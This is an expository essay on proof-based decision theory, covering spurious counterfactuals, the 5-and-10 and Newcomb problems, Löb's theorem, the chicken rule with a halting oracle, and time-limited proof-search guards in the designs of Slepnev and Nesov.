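# Diagonalization safeguards and tunable parameters in agent designs

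## How reasoning about its own code can mislead an agent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions, and its textbook form starts from a table that pairs each action with its consequences. In one branch, which grew up largely on the web forum LessWrong after 2009, agents have no such table. They are computer programs that run inside a larger program, and they must work out what each action would bring about from the source code of both. A deterministic program has exactly one output, so its other "possible" actions are logically impossible, and an agent that knows enough about itself can prove this. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use the word "counterpossible" for the question of what would happen if the program returned something that it does not return. Classical logic is little help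 in answering this question, because anything follows from a false assumption.

### A program inside a program

Let A be the agent program and U the world program. A returns an action. U contains A as a subprogram, calls it, and returns a number, the utility. A can read the source code of both, so in principle nothing about the situation is uncertain. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev formulated the problem this way in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). He looked for a single agent program that would make U return as high a value as possible in many different worlds, without knowing beforehand what U is.

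His agent searches for proofs. For that it needs a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and their runs, so "A() = 1" is a sentence of arithmetic like any other. Assume from here on that PA is sound, which means that it proves only true sentences. The agent then works like this:

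```
def A():
    for every PA proof of length at most N:
        if it proves "A() = a → U() = u" for some a and u:
            record the pair (a, u)
    return the a from the recorded pair with the largest u
```

Programs of this kind are called proof-based agents. Most are models of updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should choose the policy whose adoption by its algorithm has the best consequences. When the agent makes only one choice and observes nothing first, a policy is just an action.

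The trouble starts with the meaning of the arrow in the algorithm. It is the plain "if … then" of logic, which is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false.

### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and U returns the value of the bill:

```
def U():
    if A() == 10: return 10
    else: return 5
```

This code implies both "A() = 5 → U() = 5" and "A() = 10 → U() = 10", regardless of how A is written. An agent that compares these two statements chooses the 10.

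Suppose, though, that A returns 5. Then "A() = 10" is false, so "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is true. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, calls a statement that is true only because the agent does not take the action in question a "spurious counterfactual". If the agent finds proofs of "A() = 5 → U() = 5" and "A() = 10 → U() = 0" before any others, it compares 5 with 0 and returns 5, which makes the second statement true. PA has proved nothing false and the agent has followed its rule, but it gets half the money it could have had. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, stress that the error is stable, since there is no false belief for further reasoning to correct.

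Only a spurious statement that undervalues an action can trap the agent in this way. If the agent acted on "A() = 10 → U() = 1,000,000", it would take the ten, U would return 10, and PA would have proved a falsehood. A sound system therefore never yields that proof. The LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an informal version of the problem in which the spurious statement overvalues an action. The algorithm reasons that it will never take the $5, that taking the $5 therefore implies any payoff, and that it should take the $5. A sound proof searcher cannot complete that argument, because taking the $5 would make the first step false. The entry adds that an algorithm's vulnerability depends on what it may deduce about itself.

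The protection comes from the agent's own action, and it disappears when the agent evaluates another program. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which the actions High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. They use a proof-based procedure to find the best action for a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it recommends Med. Nothing the procedure does can make the program return Med, so the implication remains vacuously true.

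Slepnev's 2010 agent exploits the same asymmetry. Suppose N is large enough for the search to cover the two short proofs that come from U alone. The largest recorded utility is then at least 10. The agent returns the corresponding action, which makes the "if" half of the winning statement true. By soundness, the "then" half is also true. U never returns more than 10, and it returns 10 only if the agent takes the ten, so the agent takes the ten. But if N is too small, the search misses the proof that taking the ten yields 10. If an agent has no N and stops as soon as it has one proved utility for each action, its choice depends on which proofs it finds first.

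### Why the agent's action is always provable

PA can prove what any halting program returns, because the run has finitely many steps and PA can verify each one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, make the general point that a successful simulation is a concrete proof of the simulated program's behaviour. So if A returns 5, PA proves "A() ≠ 10", and a line or two later it proves "A() = 10 → U() = 0" and every other implication that begins with "A() = 10".

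Spurious proofs exist in unlimited supply alongside the natural ones, so it matters which kind the agent finds first. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2012) gives the extreme case of a contrived inference system that lists the bad statements at the very top. Everything the system lists is true, but only because the agent acts on the list.

A harmful proof has to be short enough for A's proof search to find before A acts. A proof that retraces A's run is too long, because the run includes the search itself. Its transcript is therefore longer than any proof the search examines, and A acts long before it could reach it. A harmful proof must instead establish what A does without running A, and a theorem of mathematical logic shows how such short proofs can arise.

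### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem concerns sentences for which PA can prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true". In every such case, PA proves the sentence itself. Writing □φ for the arithmetical sentence "PA proves φ", and PA ⊢ φ for the fact that it does:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains that PA ⊢ φ is an assertion made from outside the system, whereas □φ is a sentence that can be used inside PA's own proofs. Löb's theorem shows that PA can prove "if PA proves φ, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it also proves. This is surprising because the implication looks like a modest claim about each sentence.

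The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* traces the result to a question that Leon Henkin raised in 1952, whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Martin Löb answered it in 1955. The proof resembles Curry's paradox, the trick of "proving" that Santa Claus exists from the sentence "if this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists". Löb puts provability in the place of truth:

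1. A standard construction, the diagonal lemma, supplies a sentence S for which PA proves S ↔ (□S → φ).
2. From a proof of S one can build a proof of □S → φ and a proof of □S, and joining them gives a proof of φ. PA can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves □S → □φ.
3. The hypothesis of the theorem is □φ → φ. With step 2 it gives □S → φ.
4. By step 1 that is equivalent to S, so PA proves S, and therefore also □S. Step 3 then gives φ.

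An agent can unintentionally meet the hypothesis of Löb's theorem. If its code guarantees that a proof of φ would trigger an action that makes φ true, PA can prove □φ → φ from the code, so PA proves φ.

Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), turned this into a working example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs threaten UDT. He gives the agent a helper program that searches for a proof of one statement, roughly "taking the five yields 5, and not taking it yields at most 5". The agent acts on any valid proof of that form, so a proof would make the statement true, and by Löb's theorem one exists. The helper finds it and the agent takes the five. The helper is odd because it skips every natural proof it encounters. But Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent with no helper that takes the ten by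 default and switches only if it finds a proof that the five is better, and it too takes the five if its search runs long enough.

The difficulty remains when an agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. If the agent is certain it will not take the ten, then calculating the expected utility of taking it requires conditioning on an event of probability zero, and the formula gives 0/0.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

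One might ask why the agent reasons about "A() = a" at all. It could treat U as a function of the action, plug in 5, plug in 10, and compare. For the two bills that works perfectly well. Newcomb's problem shows why these theorists want more. A predictor offers an agent two boxes, one with $1,000 and one that is opaque. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. With action 1 for taking the opaque box alone and action 2 for taking both:

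```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1: return box2
    else: return box1 + box2
```

U calls A twice, once as the prediction and once as the choice. An agent that holds the contents of the boxes fixed while it varies its choice will take both boxes, since that adds $1,000 either way, and it gets $1,000. But PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000" from the code of U alone. A proof-based agent that acts on those two statements takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

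Plugging in an action would give the same answer here, provided that someone marks both calls. But the predictor might instead run a differently written program that always returns what A returns. This is the main reply to the plug-in proposal in the discussion under Slepnev (2012), *A model of UDT without proof limits*. Commenters there point out that one can rewrite a world program as a function of the agent in many ways, and if a rewrite includes the original but misses a reworded copy, the agent would act against its own double. A proof search doesn't need the calls to be marked, because it can find a proof that the two programs return the same value. Benson-Tilsen concedes that plugging in would evaluate actions correctly in the simple worlds of *UDT with Known Search Order*, but keeps the logical statements for agents that must deduce which programs are their copies. Nesov had described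 the same outlook in a 2010 post, *Controlling constant programs*, in which the agent controls U's output even though U takes no parameters and its output is already settled.

An agent that reasons about its own code can be misled by spurious counterfactuals. If it first finds "A() = 1 → U() = 0" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000", it takes both boxes (A() = 2), which makes both statements true.

### Diagonalization

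There is an old method for making a program unpredictable, and the proof that the halting problem has no solution is its best-known use. Suppose there were a universal predictor H that takes any program and correctly outputs whether it halts or runs forever. Then someone could write this:

```
def D():
    if H(D) == "halts": loop forever
    else: stop
```

Whatever H outputs about D is wrong, so H cannot exist. Nesov reads D as an agent that checks what the predictor H concludes about it and then does the opposite. Diagonalization means building a program to contradict a given predictor or proof system in this way.

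The method also works on predictors that do exist, as long as the agent has enough computing power to anticipate their conclusions, but the effect can be different. A sound proof system never proves anything false, so if the agent would contradict any proof about its action, the system cannot prove what the agent will do. The agent in the 5-and-10 problem needs exactly this absence of proof.

### Two repairs and two yardsticks

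A safeguard is a self-referential clause that stops an agent's knowledge of its own choice from corrupting that choice. The leading example is the chicken rule, which makes the agent immediately take any action it can prove it does not take. Benson-Tilsen mostly defends the rule but admits that the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge.

The alternative is a tunable parameter, a number or function in the agent's code that the decision problem does not fix, such as the proof limit N in the basic agent. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, came to dislike N and called it a "magic constant" because nobody can derive it from the world program.

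Both repairs are arbitrary, in different ways, and can be compared on two criteria. The first is robustness, which means that the agent still acts well when the problem, the proof search or the parameter changes slightly. Slepnev's post, written as cousin_it, gives a simple test, which is to add a long, pointless computation to the branch of U that pays 10. The payoffs stay the same, but the natural proof for taking the ten now has to include the computation. The spurious proof for taking the five can ignore that branch, so it stays about as short as before. An agent that looks first at actions with short proofs may now take the five. If the long branch pays 0 instead, the same agent may take the five correctly, but for the same bad reason, so a right answer on one problem is weak evidence of robustness.

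The second yardstick is predictability. An agent is predictable if an observer, another program or the agent itself can work out its action without running it to the end. An agent's early knowledge of its own action makes spurious counterfactuals possible, yet other programs may need to foresee how it will act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Nesov points out that an agent can cooperate there if it proves that its cooperation implies the other's cooperation and its defection implies the other's defection, and that removing all predictability would hurt both players. He wants the statement "A cooperates" to stay unprovable until the agent has decided, while the conditional "if A cooperates, so does the other" remains provable. He lists as an open problem whether an agent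 can make facts unpredictable in general and still keep such conditionals provable.

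## The chicken rule with a halting oracle

The agent in the 5-and-10 problem is in danger only if its proof system can prove that it does not take the ten. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which Slepnev published in December 2011, describes an agent that rules out every such proof. Slepnev credited the basic idea to Nesov and himself. Nesov said in the comments that he had thought of the explicit rule, "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity", around April of that year. The agents being discussed then had no oracle. A few days before the post, Slepnev described a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gives a much nicer result there.

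A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports at once whether a given program halts. Consider a program that goes through all the proofs of a formal system S and stops when it reaches a proof of φ. It halts exactly when φ is provable, so the oracle settles questions of provability, and the agent uses it for nothing else:

```
def A():
    for each action a:                                   # step 1
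        if S proves "A() ≠ a": return a
    for each action a:                                   # step 2
        find a u such that S proves "A() = a → U() = u"
        if there is none: stop with an error
    return the action with the largest u                 # step 3
```

Step 1 is the chicken rule. A asks the oracle whether a proof search halts, not whether A itself halts. A proof search is an ordinary program, even when the sentence it looks for mentions A. This answers one reader who suspected that the rule was circular, since an oracle for ordinary programs cannot answer questions about programs that call the oracle. For the proof below, S seems to need only the fact that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

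### Why the agent takes one box

Let S be Peano arithmetic or any other sound system, and let U be Newcomb's problem, where action 1 is taking only the opaque box and action 2 is taking both boxes.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000". Both follow from the code of U alone.

**Lemma 2.** S proves no other utility for either action. Suppose it proved "A() = 1 → U() = 42". By Lemma 1, A() = 1 would then imply that 42 equals 1,000,000, so S would prove A() ≠ 1. Step 1 would make the agent return 1, or return 2 if S also proved A() ≠ 2 and the agent checked that first. Either way, the agent would take an action that S had proved it does not take, which is impossible because S is sound. The same argument covers action 2.

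S refutes neither action, so step 1 does nothing. Step 2 finds 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. These are the only values it can find, so the search order doesn't matter. Step 3 then returns 1. The same argument also applies to the two bills and to a Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies.

Slepnev first wrote that a triggered rule would make S inconsistent, and a reader corrected this to "unsound". An inconsistent system proves some sentence and its negation, while an unsound one proves something false. Let S be PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the new axiom produces no contradiction. But this S proves that S proves everything, and therefore that step 1 triggers on the first action it checks. If that is action 1, S proves A() = 1, and hence A() ≠ 2.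 Since S is consistent, it does not also prove A() ≠ 1. So the real agent passes the first check, triggers the rule on the second, and takes both boxes for $1,000. The agent therefore needs axioms that are true as well as consistent, and readers worked out the general form of this failure in the comments.

### A rule that never triggers

If S is sound, the agent never returns anything from step 1, but Lemma 2 fails without this rule because the rule changes what S can prove about the agent's code. Without it, S can prove A() ≠ 1 and remain sound, since nothing in the code would make that theorem false. Step 2 may then pick a spurious utility of 0 for action 1.

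A derivation in the comments makes this precise. Let a be the first action that step 1 checks, and let P be the sentence A() = a.

1. If S proves ¬P, the code returns a. S can verify this, so S proves □¬P → P.
2. S can carry out that reasoning about its own proofs, so it proves □□¬P → □P.
3. Whatever is provable is provably provable, so S proves □¬P → □□¬P.
4. Together these give □¬P → □P. If S proves ¬P, it also proves P, and is inconsistent.

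So S proves that if the rule triggers on the first check, S is inconsistent. S cannot prove that the rule never triggers, since that would prove its own consistency. For the same reason, it cannot prove Lemma 2, which asserts that certain proofs do not exist. S also cannot prove A() = 1, because it would then prove A() ≠ 2, and the agent would return 2. The argument that the agent takes one box has to be made in a stronger system, such as ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), which proves that PA is sound. If the agent uses ZFC as S, the observer has to assume that ZFC is sound.

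An observer who accepts that S is sound can therefore predict the agent's action in a few lines, as above, without running anything, but another program that reasons only in S cannot.

One reader suggested keeping the oracle but dropping the chicken rule, so that the agent skips step 1 and ignores any action that S refutes. Nesov objected that if S then proves A() = a, the agent does a regardless of its consequences. Nesov called such an agent fatalist because it tries to predict its action from the laws of nature instead of working out what it ought to do.

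Another shortcut is to look through all theorems of the form "A() = a → U() ≥ u", return the action with the highest u, and return an error if there is no highest u. This fails because the agent always returns an error. Suppose PA proves that the agent returns an error. Then PA also proves A() ≠ a for every action a, so every statement of the form above is a theorem, there is no highest u, and the agent returns an error. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if it is provable that the agent returns an error, the agent returns an error". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent returns an error, and the same argument shows that the agent does return one.

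### Getting rid of the magic constant

Slepnev wanted the oracle so he could get rid of N, the "magic constant" in his 2010 agent. Deleting N alone would not have helped, because the agent's choice would then depend on which proofs it found first. He thought an even bigger problem was that nobody could say exactly what separates spurious counterfactuals, which he called "silly", from serious ones.

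One reader proposed a test: "P → Q" is silly if its shortest proof goes through "not P", or through Q alone. Slepnev answered that others had already suggested this, and that he could break the test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on the exact order in which proofs appear. With an oracle, step 2 no longer depends on the length or order of proofs.

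In the comments under *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, Slepnev recalls that time-limited agents came first and that the oracle was mostly an attempt to avoid the arbitrary time limit. Nesov says that using an oracle removes the need to choose a limit but makes the chicken rule necessary.

Slepnev gained a definition of optimality under which the agent returns an action whenever S proves it optimal. The definition is relative to S, but it makes sense in a deterministic world because S cannot prove which action the agent will take. Nesov observed that, since S refutes no action, adding "A() = a" to S gives a consistent theory for every a, which could describe what would happen if the agent did a. At first he thought this might solve a long-standing problem about counterfactuals. He then played it down, because replacing A with an equivalent program that S cannot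 analyse would achieve something similar, and the hard part is finding every instance of A in the world to replace.

The definition doesn't specify what the agent does when step 2 finds no proof for some action, and worlds where this happens are easy to write. Slepnev hoped that the worlds the agent can handle match the "fair" problems, where utility depends only on the agent's action, but he had no strong argument for this. A world that rewards agents for having a particular source code is unfair in this sense, and for any decision theory, someone can build such a world to punish it.

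*Rational vs. real utilities* also finds a gap in step 3. If utilities are real numbers, no procedure can always decide whether two of them are equal, even with an oracle. Nesov suggested enclosing each action's utility between two rational numbers and acting once the intervals no longer overlap. One objection was that S might quickly prove A() ≠ 1 and confine the utility of action 1 to the interval [0, 0], which would make the agent take both boxes. Nesov answered that the chicken rule excludes that proof. With the rule in place, the amended agent works for real utilities as long as no two actions tie.

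This version of the chicken rule needs a halting oracle, which nobody can build. Soares and Fallenstein, whose own proof-based agent also needs one, call this forgivable in a definition of what it means to choose the best action, rather than a practical algorithm.

### What the agent cannot know about itself

The first of Benson-Tilsen's three complaints concerns the agent's sabotaged self-knowledge. Vladimir_Nesov writes that the agent makes itself "just complicated enough" that its own inference system cannot work out its decision. The damage is narrow, because S still proves what each action would lead to, which is all that steps 2 and 3 use.

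Part of the loss is also avoidable. Soares and Fallenstein's agent has no step 1. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, tries each action, and returns the first one that PA proves leads to the outcome under consideration. If PA proved A() ≠ a, it would also prove that a leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent would then return either a, which is impossible if PA is sound, or an earlier action that provably leads to the best outcome, in which case it gets that outcome. So if PA proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent gets the best outcome.

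In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2017), Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, builds a close relative of this agent in provability logic. He remarks in the comments that the chicken rule "is gone now" and that he can't remember why anyone needed it. Abram Demski replies that the rule is still there implicitly, because if the agent can prove that it will not take an action, it can prove arbitrarily good consequences for that action, and will want to take it.

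Benja Fallenstein adds an example with the two bills. If the agent breaks ties in favour of the ten, PA can apparently prove that it takes the ten. PA then also proves the spurious statement that taking the five would yield ten dollars, but this is harmless because the agent still takes the ten in a tie. If ties go to the five instead, a proof that the agent takes the ten would again yield the spurious statement, but the agent would then take the five and PA would have proved a falsehood. So no such proof exists, although the agent still takes the ten. Whether the agent can know its own choice in this example depends on a tie-breaking rule that the decision problem does not specify.

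Provability logic also lets an observer without a halting oracle work out what the agent will do. *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to turn the agent and the world into formulas. Let A₁ stand for "the agent takes action 1" and W for "the world pays 10". If the world pays 10 exactly when the agent takes action 1, its code gives W ↔ A₁. An agent that takes action 1 exactly when it can prove that this pays 10 gives A₁ ↔ □(A₁ → W). Substituting A₁ for W turns the sentence inside the box into A₁ → A₁, which is trivially provable, so A₁ is true. An ordinary computer can do such calculations for any problem that fits the format, even though it could never run the agent itself.

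Benson-Tilsen's second worry is that an agent able to edit its own source code might delete the chicken rule, and he leaves the question open. In a sound system the rule never triggers, so keeping it does no harm, but the agent cannot prove this. PA can prove that the one-line program "return 1" gets the million in Newcomb's problem, but it cannot prove the same of a successor that plays chicken. An agent that picks its successor by proof may therefore have a reason to prefer the simple program, at least when it knows which problem the successor will face.

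The third complaint is that the rule has no straightforward probabilistic version. For an agent that uses probabilities, the counterpart of a refuted action is an action with probability zero, and Demski points out that a chicken rule is useful there because it keeps the agent from dividing by zero. The obvious version tells the agent to immediately take any action it assigns probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that in a framework Paul Christiano and colleagues devised for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this rule may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, a quantity above zero but below every positive real number. The objection stands because an infinitesimal probability is a poor basis for an expected utility.

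### Proofs about a mental image

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that the rule looks for the wrong proofs. Suppose an agent pictures the number it is about to choose just before choosing it, and at no other time. From brain scans, one could perhaps prove that it will picture a 5 without first proving anything about its choice. One could also prove that if it chooses the 10, it will have pictured a 10. Assuming that it chooses the 10 then implies that it pictures both numbers, and from this contradiction one can prove that choosing the 10 yields any utility at all. The post makes the same argument with a perfect predictor in place of the mental image. The rule is supposedly not triggered, because the agent has proved facts only about correlates of its choice.

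With an oracle this does not work. The two facts combine:

1. S proves that the agent pictures 5, and so does not picture 10.
2. S proves that if the agent chooses 10, it pictures 10.
3. Therefore S proves that the agent does not choose 10.

Step 1 of the algorithm checks whether a proof of line 3 exists, whether or not anyone has written it down. One does, so the agent takes the 10, and S has proved a falsehood. A sound S therefore cannot contain both premises. The same is true of any correlate, because a contradiction derived from "A() = 10" is already a proof of A() ≠ 10. An outside observer may hold both premises in another system, but the agent does not act on proofs in that system.

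The objection applies when the search is bounded. Line 3 needs a slightly longer proof than the two facts it rests on, so a guard that stops too early can miss it while step 2 still finds the spurious utility. Letting the guard search longer proofs than step 2 does fixes this, but it reintroduces a parameter that someone has to choose.

The post also calls the rule a hack that forbids one contradiction without defining how to construct counterfactuals. The reply about the oracle does not address this criticism, and Nesov's second thoughts about his consistent theories support it.

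### Two agents that check in different orders

The algorithm does not specify the order in which step 1 checks the actions, but an argument from March 2013 shows that the order matters. In the example, two agents that both use PA play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agents are identical except that A checks "defect" first and A′ checks "cooperate" first. Each cooperates with an exact copy of itself.

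A model of PA is a mathematical structure in which all of PA's axioms, and therefore all its theorems, hold. Since PA cannot prove its own consistency, there are models in which the sentence "PA is inconsistent" is true. In such a model the chicken rule triggers on the first check, so A defects and gets 5, while A′ cooperates and gets 0. Because PA's theorems hold in this model too, PA cannot prove that defecting gives A anything other than 5, or that cooperating gives A′ anything other than 0.

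In the real world, the rule does not trigger. Suppose A gets through step 2. Then it has proved that defecting yields 5, the highest payoff in the game, so it defects. By soundness it really gets 5, which means that A′ cooperated. But the only utility A′ can prove for cooperating is 0, and defecting always yields more than that, so A′ does not cooperate. This is a contradiction, so A never gets through step 2 and stops with an error.

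Merging the checks into one search, in which the agent acts on the first theorem of the form "A() ≠ a" that it finds, shifts the problem to the order of the theorems, which may differ between two agents. Slepnev claimed success only for the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents, so the argument does not refute his result. It does count against the rule's robustness, because reordering a loop is a very small change to a program. Slepnev's rule replaces a length limit with an ordered list of actions, and the world program supplies neither the limit nor the order.

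## Time limits on proof search, with and without a guard

Nobody can build a halting oracle, so an agent that runs on a real computer must stop searching for proofs at some point. Between 2010 and 2012, Slepnev and Nesov described three computable agents that set this stopping point in different ways, and the problem with the two bills is enough to compare them. Suppose the shortest PA proof of "A() = 5 → U() = 5" has 250 symbols, the shortest proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 10" has 300, and both use only the code of U. These are the intended proofs, and L is the length of the longer one, so L = 300. Real lengths depend on the notation, and these figures only show how each design scales.

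### A fixed limit and no guard

The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* records every utility that it can prove in at most N symbols, and acts on the highest. With the lengths above, its behaviour changes at two values of N:

- If N is below 250, the agent records nothing. It would act on the highest utility it had recorded, and soundness would make that statement true of the action it took. The only statements that could be true in this way need at least 250 symbols.
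- If N is between 250 and 299, the agent learns what the five is worth but not what the ten is worth, and takes the five.
- If N is 300 or more, it takes the ten.

Slepnev's algorithm doesn't specify what the agent does in the first case. When a reader asked about it, he suggested that the agent could return a random action, or zero. The agent always halts. The same reader had at first worried about an infinite regress when two copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the agent only lists proofs up to a set length and never runs itself.

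N = 300 is enough for the agent to choose correctly, but not to rule out every spurious statement. One of the readers gave a stronger argument, in which the intended proofs refute the spurious ones. Suppose the agent finds a proof of "A() = 5 → U() = 3". Together with the intended proof that taking the five yields 5, this gives A() ≠ 5, from which PA proves "A() = 5 → U() = 1,000,000" in another line or two. If all of this fits within N, the agent acts on a proved utility of at least 1,000,000. U never returns that much, so PA would have proved a falsehood, and the spurious proof therefore can't exist if PA is sound. Both proofs must fit within the limit together, so ruling out every spurious statement with a proof of up to L symbols requires N to be slightly above 2L. At N = 300, the agent may still prove a spurious value for the five, but this does no harm because it takes the ten anyway.

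So the agent without a guard contains the implicit chicken rule that Demski later noticed in Slepnev's 2017 agent. Slepnev described the effect in the original post, before anyone had written the rule down.

A reader wondered why the agent could not follow the same argument itself, conclude that it will take the ten, and so prove that it will not take the five. The reader's own answer was that the argument assumes PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. By checking every proof of up to N symbols, PA can show that none reaches a contradiction, but that proof is far too long for the agent to find.

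The fixed limit fails when the world program becomes harder to analyse. The test that cousin_it proposed adds a pointless computation to the branch that pays 10. If this lengthens the intended proof for the ten from 300 symbols to 5,000, an agent with N = 1,000 takes the five because its search ends before it can prove what the ten is worth, not because it finds a spurious proof. Raising N fixes this, and the only drawback is a longer running time.

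Other problems have no short proof to find. The method works in a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical players with the same payoffs, but Slepnev expected it to fail if the payoffs were even slightly unequal.

### A guard of fixed length

The oracle version of the chicken rule checks all proofs, however long. In March 2012, Vladimir_Nesov pointed out that an agent without an oracle needs much less, because it only has to avoid predicting its decision until it has made it. If someone knows by when it will decide, the agent can check for proofs about its own action up to that point and contradict any that it finds. Nesov calls this the finite diagonal step. With G for the length of the longest proof that the guard checks, the agent is:

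```
def A():
    for every PA proof of length at most G:          # guard
        if it proves "A() ≠ a" for some a: return a
    for PA proofs in order of length:                # main search
        note the first utility proved for each action
        stop when every action has one
    return the action with the largest noted utility
```

How long must the guard be? Nesov derives the bound for Newcomb's problem, and the derivation for the two bills is the same:

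1. The main search goes through proofs in order of length and both intended proofs have at most L symbols, so the search stops by the time it has covered length L. A spurious statement can do harm only if its proof has at most L symbols.
2. Suppose there is one, say a proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 0".
3. The intended proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 10" also has at most L symbols.
4. Written one after the other, the two proofs take up at most 2L symbols. Since 0 and 10 are different numbers, a few more symbols, say c of them, give A() ≠ 10.
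5. If G is at least 2L + c, the guard reaches this refutation, and the agent takes the ten. PA has then proved a falsehood. Since PA is sound, the proof in step 2 does not exist.

The same argument applies to the five, so the main search can find only the intended values, 5 and 10, and the agent takes the ten. If c is 20, the guard has to cover 620 symbols.

A shorter guard gives a weaker guarantee. If it covers only what the main search covers, the agent cannot prove what it will do before acting, but a spurious statement could still be proved without refuting the action along the way. The second L in the bound handles this case and gives Nesov the same guarantee as the oracle, "albeit at the cost of having to know L".

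For the two bills as they stand, the guard has no advantage over a plain limit of 300, which leads to the same choice and requires its designer to know L just as much. The designs behave differently when someone underestimates L. Suppose again that the padding lengthens the proof for the ten to 5,000 symbols, and that both N and G are 1,000. The agent with the fixed limit is certain to take the five. The guarded agent keeps searching until it finds a value for the ten, so it may well reach the intended proof and take the ten, but a guard of 1,000 symbols no longer excludes a spurious proof that comes earlier.

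### When L depends on the guard

A reader called endoself pointed out that the length of the guard is part of the agent's source code, so changing it may change the length of proofs about the agent. Raising G could then raise L, and for some agents no G might be large enough. Nesov agreed that this was possible. In the example, L does not depend on the guard, but in general the designer needs an L that is still an upper bound after the guard based on it is added.

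L(G) is the length of the intended proofs when the guard has length G. The designer needs G ≥ 2L(G) + c. If the proofs don't involve the internals of A, as with the two bills, L(G) is constant and a guard of 620 is long enough. If the proofs have to quote the number G ten times in decimal notation, a guard of 1,000 adds 40 symbols, so L is 340 and the bound is 700, which is under 1,000. Quoting G adds few symbols because its number of digits grows much more slowly than G itself.

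No guard is long enough, however, if the intended proofs have to retrace the guard's search step by step, because L(G) is then larger than G for every G. This could happen in a world where the payoff depends on how long the agent runs. So endoself's objection doesn't affect Nesov's result for Newcomb's problem, but it does show that lengthening the guard is not a general solution.

### A guard that sets its own length

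Eleven days after Nesov's post, Slepnev published a design that does not need to know L. It turns the order around, so that the agent first finds its arguments and then decides how far to guard them:

```
def A():
    search for PA proofs of "A() = a → U() = u"      # step 1
        until every action a has one
    L = length of the longest proof found
    for every PA proof shorter than f(L):            # step 2
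        if it proves "A() ≠ a" for some a: return a
    return the action with the largest u from step 1 # step 3
```

Here f is a fast-growing function, for example f(L) = 10^L. The L in the code is the length of the longest proof the agent has found, whether intended or spurious. This L equals 300 only if step 1 has gone well.

Suppose that step 1 finds a spurious proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 0". The proof has to state its conclusion, which refers to U, so L is probably larger than the length of U's source code. U is a simple program, so a guard of 10^L is more than enough for the intended proof that taking the ten yields 10. Together, the two proofs refute A() = 10. Step 2 finds this refutation and takes the ten, which makes A() = 10 true. A sound system cannot refute a true statement, so step 1 cannot have found the spurious proof.

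The argument requires that L + K + c < f(L), where L is the length of the proof the agent found, K is the length of the intended proof, and c is the small number of symbols needed to join them. With f(L) = 10^L, a spurious proof of 100 symbols would set the guard at 10^100 symbols, while deriving a contradiction between it and the intended proof takes only about 420. Slepnev concluded that the same agent would also solve Newcomb's problem and the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma.

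No plain limit can match that. N and G have to be large enough for the problem at hand, and somebody must find out how large, while the same f works for a whole class of problems. But nobody can derive f from the world program either. Slepnev had complained of the "magic constant" in his first agent, and this design replaces it with a magic function.

The design also no longer guarantees that the agent halts. If PA proves no utility for some action, step 1 never ends. The main search in Nesov's agent has the same weakness.

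### Would L + 1 do?

A reader asked why f had to grow fast. The agent never considered proofs longer than L in step 1, so a guard covering all proofs up to length L should be enough, and f(L) = L + 1 achieves that.

Nesov's reply was about what makes an argument natural. With f(L) = L + 1, a proof of length L could give an action one utility while a proof of length L + 10 gives it a different one. Ten symbols seems a poor reason to trust the first proof more than the second. If the nearest rival has at least 10^L symbols, the first argument is clearly better. Step 2 creates this gap rather than just checking for it, because the agent would contradict any shorter refutation.

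The respondent argued that L + 1 still protects the agent against every spurious argument that begins by proving A() ≠ a, since the refutation is then part of the longer proof. The respondent also asked whether anyone had an example of another kind of spurious argument, and Slepnev offered none. He agreed that L + 1 should work in practice, and said that fast growth was mainly for reassurance and to make it easier to prove things about the agent.

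The second reason is substantial. The correctness argument relies on a conflict between the spurious proof and the intended one, and a guard of L + 1 is too small to include the intended one. A spurious proof of 200 symbols would need a guard of about 520 for the conflict to arise, but L + 1 stops at 200. An agent with this guard may still behave well, but Slepnev's proof that it does no longer applies.

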